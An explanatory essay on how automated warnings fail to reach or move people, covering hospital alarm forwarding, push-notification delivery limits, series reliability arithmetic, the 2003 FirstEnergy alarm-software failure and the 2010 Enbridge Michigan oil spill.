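# Do Warnings from Automated Systems Reach People? Alerts That Pass Through Intermediaries

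## How a warning travels from a machine to a person

An automated warning is a signal that a machine produces when its measurements or rules indicate a problem, so that a person can step in. Heart monitors, pipeline controls and the software that runs websites all produce them. In the simplest case, the machine sounds a horn and somebody nearby responds. Often nobody is nearby, and the warning has to pass through servers, networks, messaging companies, phones and sometimes other people before it reaches someone who can act on it.

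An alert chain is the sequence a warning follows from the system that detects a problem to the person who can act on it. Each transfer along the chain is a hop. A relay is any machine, service or person that receives a warning and must pass it on. The endpoint is the phone, pager or screen where the final recipient should notice the warning.

### Why warnings pass through intermediaries

Hospitals show most clearly why warnings pass through intermediaries. Their alarms used to sound only at the bedside device, or at the device and a central station down the hall. The caregiver in charge of a patient may not hear an alarm like that, so hospitals buy systems that forward alarms to staff, according to *Evaluation Background* (2016) from ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical equipment. One nurse also covers several patients in separate rooms, just as one on-call engineer may cover hundreds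 of servers while asleep at home.

The other reason is noise. People who receive many alarms that need no action develop alarm fatigue, which Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, describe as desensitisation that leads to longer response times and missed alarms. Jacques (2017), in *Factors that Affect Design of Secondary Alarm Notification Systems*, explains how giving nurses another alerting device can help, while acknowledging that the idea sounds odd. The device can send a message to only the person responsible, whereas a horn reaches everyone within earshot, so the hospital can switch off some of the horns. The hospital can also split the work, so that a care assistant is alerted to a loose electrode and a nurse to a dangerous heart rhythm.

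Middleware makes this possible. It sits between the detecting device and the endpoint, and its rules determine who gets which warning. It also keeps logs, which let a hospital find the alarms that waste the most attention. Jacques warns that forwarding won't reduce alarm fatigue unless the hospital limits what it forwards, and early experience supports her. Jahrsdoerfer and McAlpine, in *Reducing Interruption Fatigue with Advanced Alarm-Safety Middleware*, report that hundreds of early installations made little progress against alarm fatigue because their designers aimed to make alarms audible everywhere, and the extra alarms made the fatigue worse. Both worked for a middleware vendor with a newer product to sell, but they were admitting a problem in their own industry.

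Hospital engineers distinguish primary from secondary notification. The alarm at the machine is primary, and the copy sent to a carried phone or pager is secondary, or "ancillary" in ECRI's *Using Third-Party Software for Alarm Notification* (2017). Jahrsdoerfer and McAlpine trace the distinction largely to the way US regulators clear devices for sale. The labels can mislead, because once a hospital has silenced the bedside horn, the "secondary" message may be the only one anyone notices. A Dutch guideline, NVKF's *Guideline for Patient Monitoring and Medical Alarm Systems in hospitals* (2025), includes an option to count a forwarded alarm as the primary one. Yet a forwarded alarm may pass through products from several vendors, and ECRI found that hospitals sometimes use these products for alarms although the regulator had cleared them for something else or had not reviewed them.

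### One warning, step by step

Jacques gives the example of a patient in room 1023 whose heart rate jumps to 224 beats per minute, above the monitor's limit of 200. In the detection step, the monitor compares the reading with the limit. Deciding whether to alert is a separate step, because a reading beyond the limit need not produce a message. In room 1024, another patient's oxygen saturation falls to 88, below the limit of 90, but the hospital delays oxygen alarms by 30 seconds because most of them resolve within that time. This one does too, so no alert goes to the nurse's phone.

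Room 1023 has no such delay, so the warning goes on to routing, where the middleware matches the bed to a nurse and the nurse to a phone. This step is fragile because hospitals often keep their staff assignments in several programs that have to be consistent. If a bed has no phone assigned to it, its warning reaches nobody, and NVKF advises that the other phones on the ward should sound an alarm when that happens.

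The hospital's servers and Wi-Fi transmit the message, ideally within ten seconds by NVKF's standard. The endpoint then presents the event, which can appear as "HR > 200" or as "HR = 224", perhaps with the breathing rate and oxygen level beside it. A nurse who reads the second version can judge much better how quickly to respond.

Psychologists who study warnings divide a person's response into stages. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list these as switching attention to the warning, keeping it there, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. The process can be blocked at any stage. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model for computer security and added that a person may understand that a warning means danger without knowing what to do about it. She treats the stages as a checklist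 for designers and cautions that they aren't a strict sequence, since people skip some and repeat others.

In Jacques's story, the nurse notices the alarm and understands it, but declines it because she is in another patient's room wearing an isolation gown. Accepting it would have been an acknowledgement, a person's confirmation that they have seen a warning and taken responsibility for it. Without an acknowledgement, the system escalates the warning by sending it to someone else, here the charge nurse who runs the shift. Escalation usually starts when nobody acknowledges the warning within a set time, but a refusal also triggers it. It works only if the second person has time to respond. Jacques asks how a single charge nurse is supposed to handle every unanswered alarm from a whole floor, and notes that some hospitals don't use escalation and instead have nurses hand over their alarms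 before they become busy.

### Five fates of a warning that fails

A warning may never leave the machine because the sensor has stopped, the limit is wrong, or a rule holds the message back. A hospital may reasonably choose not to forward technical alarms, in which case no phone will receive an alert about a loose electrode. The 30-second delay also withholds some alarms. Withholding an alarm may be good filtering or a failure, depending on what was happening to the patient, which the rule cannot take into account.

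A warning may also be lost on the way, and the companies that carry phone notifications publish the conditions under which this happens. According to Firebase's *Understanding FCM Message Delivery on Android* (2024), Google's service for sending notifications to apps stores up to 100 pending messages per app for an offline phone. When an app reaches that limit, the service discards all its stored messages, which may include the one that reported the original fault. The app can learn on reconnecting that messages are missing, and its developer is then supposed to fetch the current state from the source. The service also drops messages when the user has force-stopped the app. Apps that don't clean up their lists of registered devices are likely to lose 15% of their messages to inactive phones. Apple's *Sending notification requests to APNs* describes its service as "best-effort" and says it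 stores only one notification per app for an offline device, usually but not always the latest. These rules suit sports scores better than warnings.

The third possibility is that a message arrives late. Google's service keeps trying to deliver a message for up to 28 days, and Apple's may hold one for up to 30. Android phones in power-saving mode receive normal-priority messages late, and Google's service slows down senders who exceed its rate limits. A heart-rhythm alarm that arrives the next morning is useless, but the statistics still count it as delivered.

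A warning can arrive on time with its meaning changed. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how this happened to data on a network at MIT. The network checked every packet for errors on every hop, so programmers concluded that it was reliable. But the checks did not cover data inside the gateway computers between hops, and one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million. Although every hop passed its check, the fault gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts. People also alter warnings, usually by explaining them away, as when someone decides that the sensor must be faulty and passes on that conclusion instead of the alarm. Cranor observes that experts may be more inclined than novices to second-guess a warning and wrongly decide that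 the risk is small.

Finally, a warning can arrive intact on the right person's screen without that person noticing it. Cranor cites user studies in which some people had never noticed the padlock icon in their web browser, and an eye-tracking study in which most participants did not look for it. She adds that designers easily overlook this kind of failure because the display worked.

### "Sent", "delivered", "seen" and "acted on"

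These outcomes are hard to tell apart afterwards, partly because each relay counts something different. Firebase's *Life of a message* (2019) explains that when an alerting program gets a success code from Google's service, it means only that the service will start trying to deliver the message. Firebase's *Understanding message delivery* defines four counts. "Sends" are messages that Google has queued or passed to another company such as Apple. "Received" counts messages that reached the app, and is available only for Android. "Impressions" are notifications that appeared on the display, and "opens" are notifications the user tapped.

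Companies define "delivered" differently. In Firebase's reports, a "delivered" message has reached the device, though the notification may never have appeared on the screen. OneSignal sends notifications through Google and Apple, and its *Notification delivery* uses "delivered" to mean that Google or Apple accepted the message. It counts arrival separately, as "confirmed receipt". Someone who reads "98% delivered" on a dashboard therefore needs to know which company's definition applies.

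All of these are at best delivery receipts, which show that a message reached a device but not that a person noticed it. Saltzer and colleagues made the general point about the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned a receipt for every message it delivered. The receipts were never very helpful to the programs using the network, because what mattered was whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only that computer could confirm it. When the recipient is a person, the nearest equivalent is an acknowledgement, which some pagers cannot send. Even an acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone acted, since a nurse can press "accept" and then meet another emergency in the corridor. Jahrsdoerfer and McAlpine treat the case as closed only when a qualified caregiver has reached the room, responded to the patient and acknowledged the alarm.

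### Silent failures

Suppose the link between the middleware and the phones breaks. If the phones show a red banner, the nurses know they have lost their alarms. This is an announced failure, and it is only a nuisance because they can go back to walking the ward and watching the central screen. If the phones show nothing, the nurses assume there are no alarms and carry on as before. This is a silent failure, a break in the alert chain that looks the same to the recipient as having nothing to report.

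An unnoticed break is worse than a known one because nobody switches to the backup or starts a repair, so warnings keep getting lost until something else exposes the break. That takes longer when warnings are rare. Hospital staff who expect an alarm every few minutes will soon wonder about the silence, but an engineer whose pager normally goes off twice a year could be unreachable for months without suspecting it.

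NVKF asks hospitals to make sure that users can always tell whether the alarm system is working, and to have an emergency procedure for when it isn't. One way to check that the system is working is a heartbeat, a regular "still working" signal whose absence triggers a warning. Another is an end-to-end test, in which someone sends a test warning from the source under working conditions and the intended recipient confirms that it arrived. NVKF wants users as well as technicians to check the system after every upgrade.

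### The arithmetic of hops

Some of this can be put into numbers. If a warning has to survive every hop, and the hops fail independently of one another, then its chance of arrival is the product of the hops' reliabilities:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this the series model. Engineers also call it Lusser's law. A military handbook on the website of NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, traces it to German work on the V-1 missile in the Second World War.

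If a warning must pass through five hops that each work 99% of the time (an illustrative figure), its chance of arriving is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. The chain loses about one warning in twenty, even though no single hop looks bad. To lose only one in a thousand, each hop would have to work about 99.98% of the time.

Adding a second chain seems an easier fix, but it helps less if both chains end at the same phone. When either chain is enough to deliver the warning, NIST's parallel model multiplies their chances of failure, and 0.049 × 0.049 is about 0.0024, a loss of 0.24%. If the chains share a phone, the warning arrives only when the phone and at least one of the two remaining four-hop stretches work. Each stretch fails about 3.9% of the time, so the chance of arrival is 0.99 × (1 − 0.0394²), or about 0.988, a loss of about 1.2%.

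| Arrangement, with every hop at 99% | Warnings lost |
|---|---|
| One chain of five hops | 4.9% |
| Two such chains with nothing in common | 0.24% |
| Two such chains ending at the same phone | 1.2% |
| Three such chains ending at the same phone | 1.0% |

When the chains share a phone, one of their five hops, warnings are lost nearly five times as often as they would be with separate phones. A third chain barely reduces the loss, because the shared phone still loses 1% of warnings however many chains there are.

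Resending a warning over one chain can reduce losses as much as adding a second chain. If the sender receives no acknowledgement and tries again, the loss falls from 4.9% to the same 0.24%, provided that the second attempt fails independently of the first. Failures are independent when the cause is a stray radio glitch, but not when it is a phone's flat battery. A hop that works 99% of the time may drop one message in a hundred at random, or it may work perfectly all year except for three and a half days when it is dead. The average is the same, but in the second case every warning sent during those days is lost, including any retries.

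Common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate paths at once, do even more damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied them for decades because they defeat the redundancy in reactor safety systems. Its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination Process* (2018) lists common design, manufacturer, testing, maintenance and environment among the possible links. In an alert chain, the link could be a power supply, a software update or a contact list with an outdated phone number. If such a fault disables both of the "fully separate" chains in the table once in every 200 warnings, the loss rises from 0.24% to about 0.74%, and the shared fault accounts for most of it. The NRC does not accept that two components are independent just because the second still worked when tested after the first had failed,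 since the poor maintenance that ruined the first may not have ruined the second yet. Plant operators have often made this argument.

A single chain can lose fewer warnings when its hops fail together. If all five hops failed on exactly the same occasions, the chain would lose 1% of warnings instead of 4.9%. But the timing of the failures matters more. A storm that causes the emergency may also take down the network, and a large fault may set off enough messages to fill the 100-message store. Reliability figures from quiet days are therefore a poor guide to reliability in an emergency.

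The formula also wrongly assumes that the person at the end has a fixed reliability. The more pointless alarms a nurse has had, the less likely she is to notice the next one. A hospital could therefore make every machine in the chain more reliable at passing on alarms and end up with fewer answered, because more pointless ones would get through too.

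## The 2003 blackout: grid operators whose alarm system had stopped

Early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without alerting anyone. It took almost an hour and a half for anyone in the control room to recognise that something was wrong with the computers. The failure contributed to a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario that began shortly after four o'clock. About 50 million people lost power, some for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on computer records, telephone transcripts and interviews.

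### How the control room turned measurements into alarms

Nobody can watch every line and power station on a grid at once. FirstEnergy used a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to collect readings from its substations and send commands back to them. A larger set of programs, the energy management system, used those readings to update the operators' screens and wall charts and to raise alarms.

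The system had two kinds of alarm. A status alarm meant that a switch or circuit breaker had opened or closed, and a limit alarm meant that a voltage or a power flow had passed a set value. The task force compares them to a car's "door open" bell and its low-fuel light. Alarms made a sound at the operator's desk, changed something on the screen and added an entry to a log.

When the alarm program failed, the rest of the system mostly went on collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. Operators who knew that the alarms had failed could have checked the grid screen by screen, though this would have been slow and they might have missed the important screen. FirstEnergy's system could also have included an alarm for the failure of the alarm program, which would have served the same purpose as a heartbeat, but it had none.

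### From the last alarm to the failed backup

The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. Soon afterwards the alarm program stalled while processing an event and produced no more alarms. New readings kept arriving and overflowed the buffers that held data waiting for the program. One operator's log has an entry marked 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. They found no sign that the operator told anyone about the loss.

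Between 14:20 and 14:25 some of the system's terminals in substations stopped working, probably because data was queuing up for them too. At 14:27 a 345-kilovolt line, Star-South Canton, touched a tree. The line tripped (its breakers disconnected it automatically) and then reconnected. The control room received no alarm.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed because of the stalled program, the queue of data for the terminals, or both. The software moved automatically to a standby server, a process called failover, but the alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed at 14:54. Failover works well when a machine breaks, but here it copied the fault to the second machine, so the two servers offered much less protection than two independent ones would have.

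With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. The paper charts were more misleading because they kept scrolling while their pens stayed at the last valid reading, drawing straight lines that could look like readings from a steady grid. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed. A few charts had their own direct feed and still worked, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which was of little use for detecting a lost line.

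### The pages that went to the computer staff

The failures of the terminals and both servers triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who began work on the servers at 14:54. They would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but the investigators found no sign that the staff told the control room, either then or when they finished.

The IT staff received pages about the server failure and acted on them, so the pages were a success by most of the measures that messaging companies use. But no step in the alert chain turned the report of a failed server into a warning to the grid operators that their alarms were off.

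At 15:08 the IT staff completed a "warm" reboot of the main server. The startup checks showed that the computer and all the expected programs were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was running, but it was still frozen and produced no alarms. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were coming through again. That question would have told the operators that the alarms had been off.

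By then FirstEnergy had lost its first major line, Harding-Chamberlin, which hit a tree and tripped at 15:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Hanna-Juniper also hit a tree and tripped at 15:32, at 88% of its rated load, and Star-South Canton tripped for good at 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

At 15:42 a control room operator told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating, and said, "I think we've got something seriously sick." This was 88 minutes after the last alarm, and it is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer trouble, though another passage in the same report says the IT staff called the operators about the alarms. The operators and IT staff discussed a "cold" reboot of the whole system, which later turned out to be the only fix. The operators decided against it because the grid was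 already precarious and the reboot would have left them with even fewer tools for an unknown length of time. Smaller lines failed one after another, and at 16:05 the loss of another large line, Sammis-Star, set off the wider collapse.

### Why the operators discounted the telephone calls

People outside the control room had been calling for over an hour. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring company that owned the other end of the Star-South Canton line, called at 14:32 to ask about the line's trip five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. The line had reconnected by then, so checking the breakers would have shown them closed. At 14:51 FirstEnergy staff discussed the call with some concern but dropped the matter because nothing in the control room supported it.

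AEP called FirstEnergy again at 15:19 and was again told that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. An AEP technician at the substation confirmed the trip. Even so, AEP decided a minute later to treat the data from its own fault recorder as a "fluke" and look for a fault in its equipment. FirstEnergy's report of no alarms seems to have led AEP to doubt a correct reading.

The operators' reasoning was sound if the alarms worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a call like AEP's puts the odds that a line has tripped at 20 to 1, and that a working alarm system misses one trip in a hundred. The absence of an alarm then cuts the odds to 20 × 0.01, or 0.2 to 1, a probability of about 17%. An operator who allows a 10% chance that the alarm system has failed should expect no alarm for 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%, of real trips. The odds are then about 2.2 to 1 that the caller is right,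 so admitting a modest chance of alarm failure would have been enough to reverse the conclusion. Pipeline control-room staff also explained away leak alarms during the 2010 oil spill in Michigan.

From about 15:35 the operators received more calls from two power stations (including the Perry nuclear plant) and another FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania. These calls should have been overwhelming evidence of trouble on their own system, but the operators began to think the problem was on "somebody else's" system. One call misled them because a tree-trimming crew that had seen a tree touch the Hanna-Juniper line named a different line. When the operator checked that line, power was flowing through it.

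The task force puts much of the blame on how little the operators told one another. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those responsible for transmission lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. FirstEnergy had no systematic briefing for incoming shifts, and its control room lacked the large wall map that many other control rooms use to show which lines are out. As a result, several people each had one or two clues, and a single odd call was easier to dismiss than six would have been.

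A warning could also have come from the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated grid reliability across FirstEnergy's region. MISO was still receiving accurate data and got alarms about the tripped breakers, but its staff missed them. An alarm gave the breaker's status, but an operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to and sometimes also which part of the monitored network that line affected. MISO learned that the Harding-Chamberlin line had tripped only when its staff reviewed the breaker log that evening. At 15:36 MISO called FirstEnergy to warn of an overload that would occur if the Hanna-Juniper line failed, but that line had failed four minutes earlier.

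### The fault in the software

FirstEnergy used GE Energy's XA/21 energy management system. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*, engineers from GE, FirstEnergy and a consulting firm spent about eight weeks searching the roughly one million lines of code that handled alarms and events. They found a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes that use the same data.

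Programs normally take turns changing shared data, because two programs changing it at once may overwrite parts of each other's work and corrupt the data. A coding error in the XA/21 let two processes write to one data structure at the same time. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop, so it kept running but never reached the next alarm. The two writes had to coincide within milliseconds, and the engineers could reproduce the failure only by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms.

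GE's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours (over 340 years) at customers' sites without triggering the bug. He doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International who had long collected cases of computer failure, disagreed. He argued that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on building robust software.

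Unum may be right about this bug, but that does not excuse the lack of any warning that the alarms had stopped. FirstEnergy told investigators that its alarm program had failed before, in other ways, so the company had reason to expect another failure. An alarm that detected the loss of alarms would not have had to identify the cause.

### How much the alarm failure mattered

The task force identifies four causes of the blackout. FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, did not know what was happening to it that afternoon, and had not kept trees away from its lines. The fourth cause was poor diagnostic support from the regional coordinators. The alarm failure is part of the second cause.

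Working alarms could not have prevented an overgrown tree from disabling the Harding-Chamberlin line, but they would have alerted operators to the failure at 15:05, 26 minutes before the Hanna-Juniper line failed. Industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to reduce the load on its other lines. The usual method, cutting back power sales between companies, takes 30 to 60 minutes and would have done little to relieve these lines. Cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron might have worked. The investigators modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41. They could not determine whether such cuts would have saved the Star-South Canton line, which already had a tree beneath it, but concluded that shedding load would have prevented the loss of the Sammis-Star line.

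Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators more time, but it is doubtful that they would have made the cuts. They had no simulator training for emergencies and could disconnect few customers by remote control. Around 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that it looked as if they were losing the system, but the company did not declare an emergency in the 20 minutes that remained.

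FirstEnergy objected that the investigators' interim report of November 2003 overstated its role. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* reports the company's argument that its own problems were among many that destabilised power flows in the north-east that day. The objection has some support. Neighbouring organisations had good data and did not prevent the collapse, and a study for the investigation found that FirstEnergy's tree-trimming was within common industry practice, though the study considered that practice inadequate. But it is hard to blame conditions elsewhere for what followed, because the task force's modelling also showed that, just before Harding-Chamberlin tripped, the grid could still have survived the loss of any single line or generator without breaching its limits.

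GE produced a patch in autumn 2003 and sent it to every XA/21 customer, more than 100 utilities. NERC, then the industry's own reliability council, gave FirstEnergy until 30 June 2004 to install all known patches. FirstEnergy had already installed GE's patch and was replacing the XA/21 with a competitor's system, as it had planned before the blackout. The task force's first demand was for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. NERC, now the official reliability organisation for the North American grid, writes and enforces such rules.

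### Control-system outages since then

NERC also collects reports of control-system failures that seriously affect a control centre's decision-making for at least 30 minutes. Its *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 such failures, none of which cut off customers or disconnected a line or generator.

| Function lost, 2018–2020 | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
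| State estimation or contingency analysis, which calculate the grid's condition and what would happen if a part failed | 103 | 47% |
| SCADA | 77 | 35% |
| Remote terminal units, which send readings from substations | 25 | 11% |
| Data links between control centres | 13 | 6% |
| Automatic control of generators | 2 | 1% |

The annual total fell from 88 to 74 and then to 58, but a change in the reporting rules explains part of the drop. Since April 2019 the mandatory standard has clearly required reports only of complete losses of monitoring or control, and many companies seem to have stopped reporting partial ones. Losses of SCADA, which NERC considers likely to be the most serious kind, rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020. The median outage lasted about an hour in each of the three years.

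NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 42 events in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was still downward. Twenty-seven were complete losses of monitoring or control. Again, none of the events caused a loss of generation, lines or customers' power. Outages between 2020 and 2024 lasted a mean of 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, which is equivalent to about 42 minutes of outage a year for each system. A few long outages can raise a mean, so the 77-minute figure does not show that outages have grown longer since the earlier study. By comparison, FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to recognise that they had a problem.

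NERC's 2026 assessment found that the grid remained reliable in 2025 but that new risks were reducing the margin for error. The American Public Power Association's summary (2026) covers findings on power-station breakdowns, data centres and batteries, but gives no figures for control-system outages.

Backup arrangements still cause trouble. PJM, the grid operator that coordinated AEP's area in 2003, describes recent failures in its presentation *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025). In one case, a failed connection between control centres left two servers each acting as the primary, with databases that no longer matched, and the control system then needed a cold start. In another, the encrypted link between two centres was up but a firewall problem blocked the data, so a check on the link alone would have found nothing wrong. NERC's June 2026 notice, *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026), lists a new case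 study titled "SCADA Failover Event".

These figures measure how long outages last, not how quickly operators learn of them. Many companies now have a support team on site around the clock alongside the operators, and NERC credits these teams with ending many failures before they reach the 30-minute threshold. They also remove the gap between computer staff and control room that did so much harm at FirstEnergy. But in several cases that Canadian coordinators reported in 2019 and 2020, operators learned of the failure late because alarms were badly configured. NERC advises companies to work out what could make each alarm fail or go unnoticed.

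Operators probably notice a complete loss of monitoring sooner than a failure like FirstEnergy's, in which readings kept arriving and only the alarms stopped. The statistics are weakest on that kind of failure because NERC's breakdown has no category for alarm processing and the mandatory standard no longer clearly covers partial losses. A company could have the same failure today and it might never be counted.

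## The 2010 Michigan oil spill: leak alarms explained away

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, had a pipeline, Line 6B, burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 17:58 on 25 July 2010. Its control room staff had plenty of alarms, unlike FirstEnergy's operators, but decided that the alarms had a harmless cause and twice pumped more oil into the broken pipe. They learned of the rupture 17 hours and 19 minutes after it happened, when a worker from a local utility telephoned. An estimated 843,444 gallons of crude oil escaped into a wetland and on into the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms, and by October 2011 Enbridge put the cost of the clean-up at $767 million. The fullest account is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

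### How the software looked for leaks

Oil that enters a full pipe should push the same amount out at the other end. Line 6B ran 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Flow meters at the terminals and at Marshall divided it into two sections, and Enbridge's Material Balance System kept an account for each. In simplified form, the calculation is:

imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

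The software used pressures, temperatures and densities to model what the flow should be, and compared the result with the meter readings. If the difference passed a threshold, an alarm appeared on the operator's screen. The software had 5-minute, 20-minute and 2-hour alarms, and the shortest period indicated the fastest leak.

The model assumed that the pipe was full of liquid. But where the pressure falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap, a condition called column separation. Oil pumped in then fills the gap, so measurements show less oil leaving the pipe than entering it, even though nothing has leaked. Column separation usually happens on high ground, and operators close the gap by raising the pressure.

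A rupture also empties part of the pipe, so a display showing column separation was no evidence against a leak. The staff had some other evidence to help them tell whether the pipe had ruptured. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and the alarm history had no earlier case of column separation near there.

### The analyst between the alarm and the operators

Enbridge controlled the pipeline from Edmonton, Alberta. An operator and a shift lead told investigators that they didn't know the balance software's displays and hadn't been trained to use it. They relied on an analyst, whose position Enbridge had created in 2008. The analyst reported to the information technology department and had no authority over the operators. The analyst's job was to judge whether the software was working correctly, but one operator said it had grown into deciding whether to shut down the pipeline.

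This made the analyst an intermediary, who received an alarm from the control room and sent back an interpretation. Two groups had written the procedures for this exchange, and the procedures did not match. The analysts' flowchart told them that when the software showed vapour in the line, they should report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to start the line to the operator. The control room's procedures led staff to expect the analyst to call the alarm "valid" or "false". Operators could restart the line without approval after a false alarm, but needed permission from a supervisor or regional manager after a valid one.

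On the morning after the rupture, a shift lead asked the analyst which kind of alarm he had. The analyst called it false because the software was unreliable during column separation. That reason meant only that the software couldn't be used to determine whether there was a leak, but the control room understood him to mean that there wasn't one.

### Seventeen hours over three shifts

The pipe burst in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once, two for abnormal pressures and one because the Marshall pumping station had shut itself down. By 18:03 the operator also had a 5-minute leak alarm. Enbridge's rules required emergency calls to field staff after three or more "leak triggers". The NTSB counts the sudden pressure drop, the station's shutdown and the leak alarm as three triggers, but nobody made the calls. The shift lead contacted the analyst, who told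 the operator at 18:05 that column separation had caused the leak alarm.

The alarm then cleared, which reassured the operators. But these alarms always cleared after a shutdown, because once the oil stops flowing there is no difference between inflow and outflow to detect. The head of the analysts' group said this was common knowledge, yet neither group's procedures mentioned it.

A new shift took over from about 20:00 after a spoken handover. The incoming operator and one of the shift leads later said that nobody had told them about the leak alarm.

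At 04:04 the operator restarted the line as planned, and eight minutes later he got another 5-minute alarm. The pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. Enbridge required operators to shut down the line if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes, but the shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping. Another shift lead used a draft procedure that started the ten minutes only after an estimated filling time, which he put at about 20 minutes. Meanwhile the operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained, "or else I'm leaking". The Tyee (2012) quotes the reply, "Well, either way it'll be fun", from the transcript.

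Around 05:00 the operator reported that oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour. Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons since the restart. He shut the line down at 05:03, 59 minutes after the restart. At the reported rate, about 390,000 gallons would have entered the line, and Sarnia would have received only 18% of it. Even if the pumps had averaged half that rate, the share would have been 36%. Under one of Enbridge's procedures, operators were to treat a shortfall of more than 10% as a confirmed leak.

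At 06:35 a shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor and asked the analyst to join the call. The analyst said the missing oil was filling the gap, and the supervisor told them to try again. The Sarnia operator, who says he had warned both shift leads and the analyst of a leak, could hardly believe it. The second attempt, from 07:20 to 07:52, produced many more alarms and almost no pressure. As his shift ended, the operator said it looked to him like a leak.

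His replacement went back through the records, found the large pressure drop from the evening before and told his shift lead. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the pipeline. The manager didn't think so. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, adding that in that weather somebody would surely notice and smell a rupture.

Residents had noticed, and the first call to the county's 911 line came at 21:25 the previous evening. Firefighters found nothing, but they were searching with a gas detector that would probably have missed crude oil unless it was held very close to the source. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated, and nobody informed Enbridge. The manager took the absence of reports as evidence that the pipe was intact.

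He agreed to a third start. Before it happened, the utility worker called at 11:17 to report oil in a creek, and Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the rupture within about a minute. At 11:41, 24 minutes after the call, an employee from Enbridge's maintenance shop in Marshall confirmed the oil on the ground.

Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, likewise concluded that Enbridge had repeatedly misread the alarms and departed from approved procedures.

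### How much oil the restarts added

The NTSB estimates that Enbridge pumped 683,436 gallons into the line during the two restarts, and gives this as 81% of the release. That percentage divides the NTSB's estimate of the oil pumped in by Enbridge's estimate of the oil spilled, and assumes that all the oil pumped in escaped. Enbridge's estimate is also doubtful, because the NTSB report cites another estimate that crews had recovered 1.2 million gallons of oil by April 2012, more than Enbridge said had spilled. If crews did recover that much, the restarts account for at most 57% of the release.

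Ten minutes of pumping at the average rate of the two restarts would have added about 75,000 gallons. Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota that released 1.7 million gallons. Then, too, the Edmonton staff had attributed the alarms to column separation and faulty instruments, and had kept pumping for more than an hour. One operator told investigators that by 2010 staff were used to exceeding the limit.

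### Whether experts should filter leak alarms

Enbridge's arrangement had a reasonable purpose. In 2010, control room staff asked the analysts to look into leak alarms an average of 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, or about 1,200 to 3,100 times a year. Ruptures are far rarer than that. One analyst estimated that three calls in five were due to column separation, and several operators said that most alarms came from column separation or instrument trouble. These recollections and call counts don't measure the false-alarm rate, but they leave little doubt that most alarms were harmless. If the company had stopped a pipeline and sent out a crew every time, the crews might soon have developed the alarm fatigue seen in nurses.

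An analyst who screens leak alarms can have an excellent record and still be useless. Suppose one alarm in 2,000 comes from a rupture. An analyst who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.95% of the time and miss every rupture. Long experience doesn't correct this, because analysts see too few ruptures to learn much from them. The analyst on duty during the restarts, who had spent 20 years as an operator, gave the same explanation as the previous evening's analyst, who had never worked in pipeline operations.

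The averages also covered the whole control room. Column separation was a common explanation for alarms across Enbridge's network, but it was unusual near Marshall. Line 6B had no recorded alarms attributed to column separation before July 2009 and three in the following year, all with the gap at a terminal far downstream of Marshall.

I would accept filtering the first alarm, when the line was shutting down and the readings were erratic, though under Enbridge's own triggers, more caution was warranted even then.

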